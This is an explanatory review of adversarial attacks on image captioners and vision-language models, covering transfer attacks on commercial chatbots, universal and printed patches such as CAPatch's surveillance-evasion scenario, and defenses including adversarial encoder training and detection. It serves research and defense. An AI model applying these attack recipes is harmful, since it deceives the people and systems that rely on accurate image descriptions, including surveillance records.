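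The comparison with whole-image matching is good evidence for this explanation. Without cropping, the altered image ended up closest to the target in the surrogates' feature space, yet it fooled the commercial models least often. Cropping the source image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the image also helped, but changing its colors did not.

Using several surrogates prevents the attack from relying on the quirks of any one model. The three versions of CLIP also divide the picture into patches of different sizes. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that smaller patches gave the perturbation finer details, while larger ones preserved its overall structure.

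*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's success depends on having several surrogates. M-Attack succeeded on 23.4% of images against GPT-5.4 and 49.2% against Claude Opus 4.6 when it used three versions of CLIP as surrogates, but on only 2% and 1% when it used one.

FRA-Attack filters the gradient before each step, keeping broad patterns and weakening very fine ones, which are more likely to be specific to the surrogate. It also compares the two images' most distinctive details, not just their overall features. It succeeded on 44.5% of images against GPT-5.4 and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6.

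*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents O-Attack, which uses more of each surrogate model. Earlier attacks matched only the final layer's features. Nie and colleagues compared the layers of two CLIP models with those of two open vision-language models, using 1,000 MSCOCO images and their captions. Some late layers before the final one resembled the other models' encoders more closely than the final layer did.

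O-Attack matches image features at several late layers of the surrogate models to both the target image and descriptions of it. It randomly switches off parts of the surrogates and penalizes perturbations that work much better on one surrogate than on another. With the same three surrogates, O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial and other leading models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack.

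### What counts as success

MSCOCO has a smaller role in these tests than in the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 source images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and used MSCOCO validation images only as targets. They had each model caption the attacked image and the target image, then had GPT-4o rate the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. They did not use the human-written MSCOCO captions, so there is no CIDEr score to compare with the white-box results.

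The success rate depends on the similarity required. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, while Yuan and colleagues mainly used 0.5. Against GPT-5.4, FRA-Attack succeeded 75.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.3 and 44.5% at 0.5.

A threshold of 0.3 can be too lenient. Three older attacks passed it for 54% to 68% of images on Gemma 3 27B, but for no more than 11% on any of five other open models. Those attacks almost certainly didn't control Gemma's captions. More likely, GPT-4o gave moderate scores to Gemma's descriptions of quite different pictures, perhaps because they were written in a similar way.

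Li, Zhao and colleagues also labeled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". In the test where M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions contained at least one keyword, but only 13% contained all of them. These attacks usually change the subject of a description without controlling the details, and they can't make the model produce a chosen sentence, as a white-box attack can.

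They also need larger perturbations. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, FRA-Attack's success rate depended on the budget as follows:

| Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

White-box attacks on OpenFlamingo needed perturbations of only 1/255 to ruin most captions and 4/255 to make the model output a chosen short sentence every time. Hiding a model's parameters therefore protects it much more against faint perturbations than against those of 16/255, the usual budget in this work.

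### Which commercial models have researchers tested?

The main results name the following versions. The dates are when the papers appeared, so the tests themselves must be somewhat older. All used a budget of 16/255 except possibly those of Nie and colleagues:

| Source | Date | Threshold | Model and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack | March 2025 | 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, o1 94%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% |
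| Yuan and colleagues, FRA-Attack | May 2026 | 0.5 | GPT-5.2 46.9%, GPT-5.4 44.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8% |
| Nie and colleagues, O-Attack | September 2026 | Probably about 0.5 | GPT-5.4 77.2%, Gemini 3.1 80.9%, Claude 4.6 81.6% |

The threshold in the last row is an inference. Nie and colleagues measured a 29.1% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, which is much closer to Yuan and colleagues' result at a threshold of 0.5 (23.4%) than at 0.3 (55.4%).

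Because Yuan and colleagues repeated M-Attack and also reported results at 0.3, its success can be followed across generations of models:

| Company | Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Yuan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95% | GPT-5.2 51.6%, GPT-5.4 55.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 78% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 67.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 77.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 80.5% |

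OpenAI's models became harder to fool with this attack, while Anthropic's became much easier. The two groups used different image pairs, and the 2025 figures come from only 100 images, but these differences are unlikely to explain changes of 40 percentage points in opposite directions. A more capable model therefore isn't necessarily harder to attack. Anthropic's newer encoders may respond to images more like CLIP does, but nothing public about these models confirms this.

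*On Success and Simplicity* (July 2026) also suggests progress at OpenAI. When asked whether attacked images and texts matched, small GPT-5 models resisted the attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. However, the task wasn't captioning, and the surrogate was ALBEF, an older model that combines images and text.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) also used ALBEF as the surrogate for untargeted captioning attacks, which succeeded on 67.71% of images against Claude 3.5 and 67.46% against GPT-4o. The paper counted an attack as successful if the new caption had a lower CLIP similarity to the image, so these rates aren't comparable with those for targeted attacks.

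Letting a model reason before it answers does little to protect it from these attacks. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, with reasoning turned on, FRA-Attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% against GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% against Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack distorts what the model sees before reasoning begins. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning could even strengthen the effect of O-Attack.

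The attacks can also work when people upload the altered images through a chatbot's ordinary website. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows conversations in the standard browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in which all three described an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. The Gemini model was 3.5 Flash and the Claude model was Sonnet 4.6, but the paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 in one place and GPT-5.5 in another. These are selected examples and give no success rate.

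Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe another October test of commercial models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack matches groups of similar patches as well as whole images, and gives less weight to groups with no good counterpart in the target. It also varies the brightness and color balance of the altered image at each step, so that the perturbation depends less on how a particular encoder handles them. They report that it beats earlier attacks on closed models, and name GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as examples of such models.

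By December 2026, all three companies had released newer models. The results above don't cover GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Guessing their robustness from earlier versions is risky because the trends at OpenAI and Anthropic went in opposite directions.

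## Can one patch or one fixed pattern fool a captioner on any image?

Most of the attacks so far add a faint perturbation to the whole image and compute a new one for each picture. A patch attack instead changes only a small area, but the change can be strong enough to see. A universal attack computes a single perturbation δ and adds it to every image. To find δ, the attacker minimizes the total loss over a set of training images:

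loss(I₁ + δ) + loss(I₂ + δ) + … + loss(I_K + δ)

A universal perturbation is usually less effective than one made for a single picture, but it takes almost no computation to apply and can work on pictures the attacker has never seen. A patch can be universal too.

### Seven squares on BLIP

*CaptionFool* describes a universal patch attack on BLIP in the white-box setting. The attack changes three, five or seven of the 576 squares into which BLIP divides an image, and seven squares cover about 1.2% of the picture. It computes them from 20 Flickr photographs:

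1. BLIP processes the photographs, and the attack averages the encoder's attention weights to find the squares that get the most attention in each one.
2. The attack picks the positions that appear most often among these squares and uses the same positions for every image.
3. It starts with random values in the chosen squares and follows the gradient to make "a picture of a [word]" more likely for the whole batch. A small extra term in the loss acts on the attention weights.
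4. After 150 steps, the squares are final and can go onto any image.

The paper tests each word on 50 MSCOCO images, so one image is worth two percentage points:

| Word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| balloon | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| dough | 24% | 80% | 86% |
| eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |
| wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |
| Average of 11 ordinary words | 46% | 83% | 94% |

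The averages come from the paper's results for individual words, which don't match the 52% it reports for three patches. Across all its word lists, the average success rate with seven patches was 94% to 96%.

The attack seems to plant a word rather than a whole sentence, although *CaptionFool* describes it as generating "arbitrary target captions". For the target "bottle", one caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which is not the sentence the loss was designed to produce.

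The paper also says that none of the ordinary words appear in MSCOCO's training captions. This can't be right for "cake" and "bottle", which are object types labeled in MSCOCO. "Eschew" is a better test, because it is rare and doesn't fit grammatically after "a picture of a". BLIP can build a rare word from several tokens, whereas older captioners chose from a fixed list of whole words.

The paper doesn't compare its chosen positions with random ones, so it is unclear how much the choice matters. In AICAttack, random pixels worked almost as well as pixels chosen by attention.

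### Can people see the patches?

*CaptionFool* limits the number of squares "to maintain visual imperceptibility", but a change to a small area can still be visible. The method it builds on, Patch-Fool, puts no limit on how much each pixel in a patch can change.

If the attack moves every color value in seven squares by half the full range, the ℓ2 distortion is about 37, compared with 2.6 for moving every value in the whole picture by one brightness step. Each square is 1/24 of the picture's width, so a person would probably notice seven squares of noise.

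In *One Patch to Rule Them All*, a post about the attack, Parekh makes the more defensible point that people still see the original image correctly. The patches cover so little of the picture that a reader could easily tell the caption was wrong.

A variant of the attack spreads the changes over single pixels to look more natural, but it has to change far more of the image. For "balloon", it succeeded on 76% of images when it changed 20% of the pixels, and on 98% when it changed 27%.

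An attacker can also keep the change both local and faint. In *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, Kwon and Kim (2022) added as little noise as possible to one chosen area of an MSCOCO image. The captioner misdescribed the altered image, but people could still recognize it. One reason to limit the area, given in *Restricted Evasion Attack*, a paper on classifiers, is that an attacker may be able to alter only part of a scene if a road sign is already in place. Kwon and Kim made their noise for a particular image, so it is not universal.

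### One faint pattern for every image

A universal perturbation can also be a faint pattern over the whole picture. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made such patterns without access to the captioners they attacked. They searched for a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 12/255 and moves the CLIP features of any image away from their original values.

They used up to 64 CLIP encoders as surrogates. Running all of them at every step would be slow, so the attack runs only a quarter of them and favors those that the pattern has fooled least so far. Each encoder gets a selection score:

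score = recent loss + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. The second term makes the attack more likely to choose encoders it has rarely used.

Huang and colleagues computed the patterns on ImageNet, then added them to MSCOCO images. The table shows how far CIDEr fell, as a percentage of each model's clean score:

| Model | 1 surrogate | 16 surrogates | 64 surrogates |
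|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 64.1% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 9.4% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 28.6% |

None of the surrogates was the encoder of an attacked model. Using more surrogates strengthened the attack in every case, but even with the strongest pattern, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 scored about 70% as high as on clean images.

The encoder doesn't explain all the differences between models. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same type of CLIP encoder, yet OpenFlamingo lost almost twice as much of its score. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 also share an encoder type, and the gap between them is even wider. The rest of the model must matter. However, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 also take images of different sizes, so the pattern had to be enlarged by different amounts.

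To a person, the patterns look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. In the paper's examples, several models described attacked landscapes as book or album covers. LLaVA captioned one as "a book cover with a picture of a river and a building". The river was in the photograph, so the pattern can add false content to a caption without removing all the correct content.

Huang and colleagues also made patterns that push the caption of every image toward a chosen description. With the target "A great white shark flying over a bridge", BLIP-2 described a city at dusk as "A photo of a shark flying over a city". The target "I am going to destroy all of your belongings" worked less well, and LLaVA's caption became "A cityscape with a bunch of luggage and bags". The pattern seems to have conveyed the idea of belongings but not the full sentence.

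They write that the responses closely match the targets, but with 64 surrogates the average BLEU-4 was only 11.3 to 17.8 out of 100. The targeted patterns can change what a caption is about, but they rarely control its wording. They still lowered CIDEr more than the untargeted patterns did on three of the four models, including LLaVA, where it fell by 45.9% on average.

Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attacked BLIP with the same budget but only one surrogate at a time. Their method combines the current gradient with the previous one and an estimate of the next few to keep the pattern from overfitting the surrogate. Their best pattern lowered BLIP's CIDEr on MSCOCO by 19%, from 131.38 to 106.60. The best of five earlier methods with the same surrogate lowered it to 114.81.

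Huang and colleagues' single-surrogate pattern caused the same 19% fall on BLIP-2. The two captioners differ, but the match is consistent with the number of surrogates being the main reason for the larger falls.

### Making a patch for the camera

A strong patch can survive being printed and photographed, but a faint pattern probably would not. *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical burglar who wears a printed patch so that an automatic surveillance log records "A bird is flying over a body of water". The paper considers both replacing the caption with an unrelated one and keeping words for people, such as "man" or "person", out of the caption.

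The first patches were made to fool only an image classifier. A patch for "bus" put that word into 40.4% of Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions, and a patch for "bird" put its word into 32.1%. But the patches kept words for people out of the captions only about 11% of the time. One caption became "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass", which adds the bird but keeps the horse.

CAPatch therefore uses gradients through the whole captioner. Its loss has four parts:

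- The caption part is a margin loss like Show-and-Fool's.
- The attention part makes the decoder give more weight to the patch when it generates words such as nouns and verbs. The loss stops rewarding this once the weight reaches 0.35, because too much attention can produce captions like "A bird is flying over a bird".
- The detection part applies only to captioners whose encoder first looks for objects and passes on features for the regions it finds. It makes the encoder find more regions that contain the patch.
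- The smoothing part penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels, because printers and cameras tend to lose them.

The attacker doesn't know exactly how the patch will appear on camera, so during training CAPatch puts it at random places in MSCOCO images and randomly varies its size, rotation, brightness and contrast. The attack minimizes the average loss over these variations, so the patch can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

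Zhang, Cheng and colleagues made patches for six target captions and tested them digitally on the test images of the Karpathy split. Each patch measured 150 × 150 pixels in a 600 × 600 image, or 6.25% of its area. The patches replaced the caption in about 90% of attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell, 85% on SCST and 65% on Up-Down, a captioner that looks for objects first. The success rate also depended on the target caption. On Up-Down, it was 87.1% for a caption about a black dog with a frisbee but only 41.7% for one about elephants.

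Size had a large effect on the results for the bird caption:

| Patch size | Share of the image | Show-Attend-and-Tell | SCST | Up-Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 2.8% | 25.4% | 50.9% | 16.2% |
| 150 × 150 | 6.25% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 72.5% |
| 200 × 200 | 11.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 89.1% |

On Up-Down, the success rate of the 150-pixel patch also fell as the number of objects in the image rose, from 69.5% with at most three objects to 37.1% with 30 or more. More objects mean more feature vectors, so the patch competes with more of them for the decoder's attention.

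### Wearing the patch

For the physical test, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues printed the bird patch on paper, 30 centimeters on each side. Four volunteers in different clothes wore it in front of a phone camera, where it filled about 5% of the picture. The researchers recorded five-second videos and gave the frames to SCST:

| Video resolution | Caption replaced | Words for people hidden |
|---|---|---|
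| 360p | 16.7% | 76.8% |
| 480p | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| 720p | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| 1080p | 94.5% | 100% |
| 4K | 95.4% | 100% |

The paper's headline success rate of 73.1% is the average of the first column. The patch succeeded more often than that on a modern camera and much less often at 360p, where it lost most of its detail.

Light and distance mattered less within the ranges tested. The patch replaced the caption in 78.7% of frames in an almost dark hallway and in 98.7% outdoors. The success rate stayed above 80% from 0.9 to 2.9 meters away, and a longer lens extended this range to 8.7 meters. At 2.9 meters, the patch filled 2.9% of the picture.

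The evidence on angle is more limited. In a digital test, patches at least 140 pixels wide still succeeded more than 80% of the time when rotated by 10 degrees. This rotation was within the picture, like tilting a photograph, so the test doesn't show what happens when the wearer turns sideways. The attack also assumes that the patch faces the camera.

On Up-Down, the printed patch replaced 91.8% of captions, compared with 72.5% for the digital patch. Photographing a patch is unlikely to make it stronger, so the volunteers' scenes were probably easier than the average MSCOCO image. The 150 frames of a five-second video are also nearly identical, so these percentages show that the effect was steady from frame to frame, but not that it would work for 90% of people or places.

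*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes a physical attack that shines a triangle of light onto a scene instead of using a printed patch, and shows captions that differ greatly from what is there. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies a universal patch to infrared images. The patch made CLIP encoders mistake people for zebras and giraffes, and the paper also tests it on captioning.

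### A patch in the scene or an edited file?

An attacker who edits a digital file controls every pixel, so they can make a new, unnoticeably faint perturbation for each picture. A universal pattern is useful when there are too many pictures for that. Huang and colleagues took 2.3 days on one graphics card to make their pattern with 16 surrogates, and the pattern could then be added to any number of images. Parekh suggests applying one patch to every image that passes through a particular channel, but the attacker must be able to change those files before the captioner receives them.

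CaptionFool also needs this access, because its squares must line up with the grid that BLIP uses to divide the image. A printed copy on a wall or a jacket would almost never line up with that grid.

A CAPatch attacker needs no access to the camera or its files but must know a lot about the captioner. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues made a patch on one captioner and tried it on others with the same type of encoder, it replaced only 31.3% of captions on average, though it kept words for people out of the caption 70.1% of the time. They considered transfer between different types of encoder difficult and didn't report results for it.

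An attacker who can query the captioner may be able to avoid this problem. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) creates patches using only a model's outputs. It reports captioning scores of 0.78 to 0.84 for targets such as "I do not know" on four open models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5.

A printed patch is also much easier to notice than an edited file, because anyone watching the video would see a large, strangely colored square on someone's clothes. The attack is therefore best suited to a system that stores captions automatically, where people watch the video only if a caption gives them a reason to.

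## Which defenses work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported defense is to train the image encoder on attacked images. With some encoders trained this way, LLaVA still describes MSCOCO images fairly well under attacks that make the standard version's captions worthless. Other defenses change the image or the prompt instead of the model, which takes less compute, but researchers have mostly tested them against attackers who don't know about them.

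### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ; I + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct output, and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximization is an untargeted attack, which looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that it uses the attacked images. In practice, training alternates between the two:

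1. It runs a few steps of PGD against the current model to get an attacked version of each image in a small batch.
2. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these attacked images.
3. It moves on to the next batch and attacks the updated model.

The attack has to be repeated during training because a perturbation exploits the model's current parameters, which training keeps changing. *AICAttack* instead retrained the captioner on a fixed set of attacked images, which seems to have made it slightly less robust.

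In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train a large vision-language model from scratch in this way. Most defenses therefore fine-tune only CLIP's image encoder, then put it back into the larger model. This is a sensible start because the encoder is LLaVA's main weakness.

### Fine-tuning the encoder: TeCoA and FARE

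TeCoA, which Mao and others introduced in 2022, uses class names. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with the text features of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog". A softmax over the similarities gives each class a probability, and TeCoA minimizes:

TeCoA loss = −log p(correct class | I + δ)

FARE, which Schlarmann, Hein and others introduced in 2024, needs no labels or text:

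FARE loss = ‖f(I + δ) − f₀(I)‖₂²

Here, f is the encoder being trained and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder. The attack adds a perturbation δ that moves f's features away from those f₀ produces for the clean image, and training reduces that distance. An unaltered image is the case δ = 0, so its features must also stay close to the original ones. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining.

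*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared TeCoA and FARE after training both on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under attacks of the same size, TeCoA classified 44.3% of ImageNet images correctly and FARE 33.3%. FARE did better at captioning. With FARE's encoder, LLaVA's CIDEr score on MSCOCO was 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, compared with 88.3 and 35.3 with TeCoA's.

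A caption needs much more than a class name. TeCoA's loss doesn't train the encoder to preserve details that the label "dog" leaves out, such as what the dog is doing or what is behind it. FARE's loss preserves whatever CLIP's features already contained.

### Why weak tests flatter a defense

Papers on robust encoders mostly use a staged attack, which Malik and colleagues call APGD-Ensemble, to avoid mistaking a weak attack for a strong defense. It follows the procedure in the original FARE paper, which tries several human captions and then attacks the surviving images again at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision. Nguyen and colleagues stop attacking an MSCOCO image once its CIDEr score falls below 10.

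An image keeps a good score only if every attack on it fails. Running attacks with more than 16 bits of precision matters because very small gradients can round to zero in 16 bits, leaving the attack with no direction in which to change the image.

A defense's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) tested LLaVA with FARE's encoder on MSCOCO at a budget of 2/255. CIDEr was 92.47 under a single run of APGD but 70.05 under the staged attack. FARE scored slightly higher than QT-AFT, a related method, under the single run and slightly lower under the staged attack.

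Reusing images made for an undefended model is a much weaker test still. Malik and colleagues crafted images with a budget of 8/255 against LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder, then gave them to a version with FARE's encoder, which scored 114.07, almost as high as its clean score of 117.94. When they crafted the images against the FARE version itself, it scored 19.13. The first test alone would have made FARE look almost fully effective.

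### Encoders trained against attacks from the start

Malik and colleagues compared eight encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B. FARE and Sim-CLIP, a similar method, fine-tune the finished CLIP encoder on attacked ImageNet images. The AdvXL encoders, which come from other research groups, learned from attacked images throughout their training on a huge collection of images and text from the web. These are the CIDEr scores on 500 MSCOCO images:

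| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Staged attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | None | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| Sim-CLIP | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXL-H | Web data, then ImageNet | 106.33 | 92.06 | 70.91 | 43.90 |
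| AdvXL-G | Web data, then ImageNet | 108.42 | 95.52 | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web data | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web data | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the standard CLIP encoder, and its clean score is almost as high. Under the staged attack, it keeps 44% of its clean score, while FARE keeps 16%. Even with the best encoders in the table, the attack removes more than half of the caption quality.

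Malik and colleagues blame FARE's lower scores on its loss, which ties the new features to CLIP's original ones and so limits how robust they can become. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because FARE's encoder was fine-tuned on ImageNet alone, while the AdvXL encoders learned from attacks on far more images and on text as well.

Retraining the language model is a less likely explanation for AdvXL's higher score. LLaVA has to be retrained to use AdvXL's features because they differ from CLIP's, whereas FARE's encoder can be swapped in without retraining. But when Malik and colleagues retrained the full language model with each encoder, AdvXL-G still scored 75.58 under APGD at 8/255, compared with 46.66 for FARE.

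They also conclude from ViT-B/16's poor results that robustness learned from images alone doesn't carry over to captioning. But this encoder is much smaller than the others, which could explain part of its weakness. Comparing AdvXL-H with AdvXLCLIP-H is more informative, because the main difference is that only one of them had a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet after the web training. That encoder did worse, by 16 points on clean images and 13 under the staged attack. Like TeCoA, it had learned to recognize labels at the expense of what captions need.

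Malik and colleagues used a quick test to predict which encoders would suit LLaVA before retraining it. They trained a single linear layer to map each encoder's features to CLIP's, then measured how well the encoder and layer together classified attacked images. Encoders trained on web data did much better than those trained only on ImageNet, both in this test and later in captioning.

Combining a robust encoder with the standard one improves clean performance but leaves the model vulnerable to attack. LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and standard CLIP scored 125.94 on clean images, higher than with AdvXL-G alone, but only 10.88 under APGD at 8/255. The attacker can corrupt the standard encoder's features, which the language model still relies on.

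Robust encoders also help against targeted attacks. FARE stopped some of Malik and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks at 4/255, but most succeeded at 8/255, as nearly all had with the standard encoder. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the attacks largely failed at both budgets, and the captions still described the pictures well.

### Training the language model as well

Training the rest of the model on attacked images might help more than a robust encoder alone. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way during instruction tuning, the stage in which its projector and language model learn to follow requests. They made the attacked images with three steps of PGD at 4/255, using gradients through the whole model.

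Because this training failed with the standard CLIP encoder, Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of a vision-language model requires a robust encoder. But they kept the CLIP encoder fixed in that experiment, so it doesn't show that training all the parts together would fail.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the MSCOCO score under the staged attack by about three points but lowered the clean score from 120.31 to 112.79, so it is worthwhile only if attacks are common.

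Letting the robust encoder change during this stage lowered the average score under the staged attack on MSCOCO and Flickr30k to 35.1, compared with 43.5 when the encoder stayed fixed. Malik and colleagues suggest that the encoder loses some of the robustness it gained in its original training. A short attack on a much smaller dataset is probably a poor substitute for that training.

### Newer ways to fine-tune CLIP

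Three methods from 2026 try to improve on FARE without the cost of training an encoder on web data.

CARE, by Nguyen and colleagues, combines TeCoA and FARE. It trains one copy of the encoder with each loss and adds a term that keeps the two copies similar on clean images. After every step, it updates a third encoder by averaging parameters:

θ_merged ← 0.999 × θ_merged + 0.001 × (θ_TeCoA + θ_FARE) / 2

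The extra term is necessary because averaging works badly when the two copies have drifted far apart.

DAFT, by Wang and colleagues, adds MSCOCO captions to FARE's loss. An attacked image's features should be more similar to the text features of its own caption than to those of any other caption in the batch:

DAFT loss = max(0, similarity to the closest wrong caption − similarity to the right caption + 0.2) + 0.5 × FARE loss

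If the similarity is 0.15 for the wrong caption and 0.30 for the right one, the first term is 0.05, so training still widens the gap. The term is zero once the right caption leads by 0.2. Most of the robustness comes from the FARE part. In a test at 2/255, averaged over MSCOCO and Flickr30k, CIDEr was 39.2 with the FARE part alone, 30.1 with the caption part alone and 41.5 with both.

TRAG, by Cui and colleagues, changes how the loss measures distance. Let Δ be the difference between an attacked image's features and the original features of the clean image, with both scaled to length 1. FARE's penalty is ΔᵀΔ, which treats all directions alike. TRAG uses ΔᵀMΔ, where the matrix M gives some directions more weight. To find these directions, they measured how CLIP's text features change when the words of a class name change slightly. The idea is that a shift in image features matters more if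 it resembles a change in meaning.

All three papers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO using several rounds of attack, and all retrained FARE for comparison:

| Method | Clean CIDEr, FARE / new method | 2/255, FARE / new method | 4/255, FARE / new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 102.4 / 103.6 | 57.1 / 59.2 | 40.9 / 40.5 |
| DAFT | 107.8 / 105.3 | 56.9 / 59.9 | 45.2 / 48.1 |
| TRAG | 115.67 / 116.15 | 70.05 / 73.47 | not tested |

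The gains under attack are at most 3.4 points, much smaller than the differences between papers, where FARE's score at 2/255 ranges from 56.9 to 70.05. FARE's training images and budgets vary by paper, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. CARE's scores under attack come from 500 images, so a two-point lead may be partly chance.

DAFT's encoder was trained on MSCOCO captions, which could have given it an advantage on MSCOCO. Its lead over FARE was smaller on Flickr30k, at 1.6 points for 2/255 and 1.2 for 4/255. AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 35 points in Malik and colleagues' test. The amount and variety of adversarial training therefore seem to matter far more than the exact fine-tuning loss.

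### Adding noise to the image

Some defenses are applied when the model is in use and require no training. The simplest is to add random noise to every image before captioning it. An adversarial perturbation depends on a precise combination of pixel values, so noise can disrupt it while leaving the picture recognizable.

Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder. Noise hardly changed the scores on clean images, but it raised the scores on attacked images from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders. It also moved the features of attacked images back toward those of the original images, and shifted them much further than it shifted the features of clean images. With a robust encoder, the features of attacked and clean images already had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so noise could bring them only slightly closer.

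An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it with a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT. At each step, the attack averages the loss over several noisy copies of the image:

(1/K) × Σ_k loss(I + δ + n_k)

Each n_k is a different sample of random noise, so a perturbation that raises this average has to work under most samples. Malik and colleagues added EOT to their staged attack, with a noise range that covered the defense's range, and the defense's noise still improved the scores substantially.

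They nevertheless warn that the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", meaning attackers who know everything about the defense and design the attack around it. They call noise a practical black-box defense, but their use of "black-box" is unusual because the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and lacks only the details of what the user does to the image.

Purification tries to remove the perturbation from the image. One version adds noise to the image and then restores it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is meant to remove the perturbation while preserving the picture's content. According to Malik and colleagues, earlier work applied this method to vision-language models to block images designed to draw out harmful responses. Blocking those images doesn't guarantee accurate captions, because a restored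 image can look natural and still have the wrong details.

### Detecting attacked images

Another approach is to caption several altered copies of an image and look for what the captions have in common. This is wasteful if most images are clean, so VALD, by Kadvil and colleagues, first tries to identify the clean ones:

1. It makes ten altered copies of the image using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The encoder computes features for all of them, and if these are similar enough to the original's on average, VALD accepts the image as clean and returns the ordinary caption.
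2. Otherwise, the model captions the original and all ten copies.
3. A small text model turns the captions into vectors and measures how much they disagree. If they agree closely, VALD returns the original caption.
4. If they disagree, a larger language model writes a new caption from the eleven. Its instructions are to keep what appears in several captions and drop what appears in only one or a few. It doesn't receive the image.

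Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold in the first step using only clean images, so that 5% of them fail it. They didn't need examples of attacks, but the threshold controls only false alarms. It doesn't limit how many attacked images pass as clean, although Kadvil and colleagues say they want to avoid such misses.

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if one image in a thousand is adversarial, VALD's first step flags about 50 clean images for every attacked one it catches. These false alarms do less harm than they would in a system that rejects suspicious images, because VALD still captions the images it flags. However, combining the captions may remove a true detail that only one of them mentioned.

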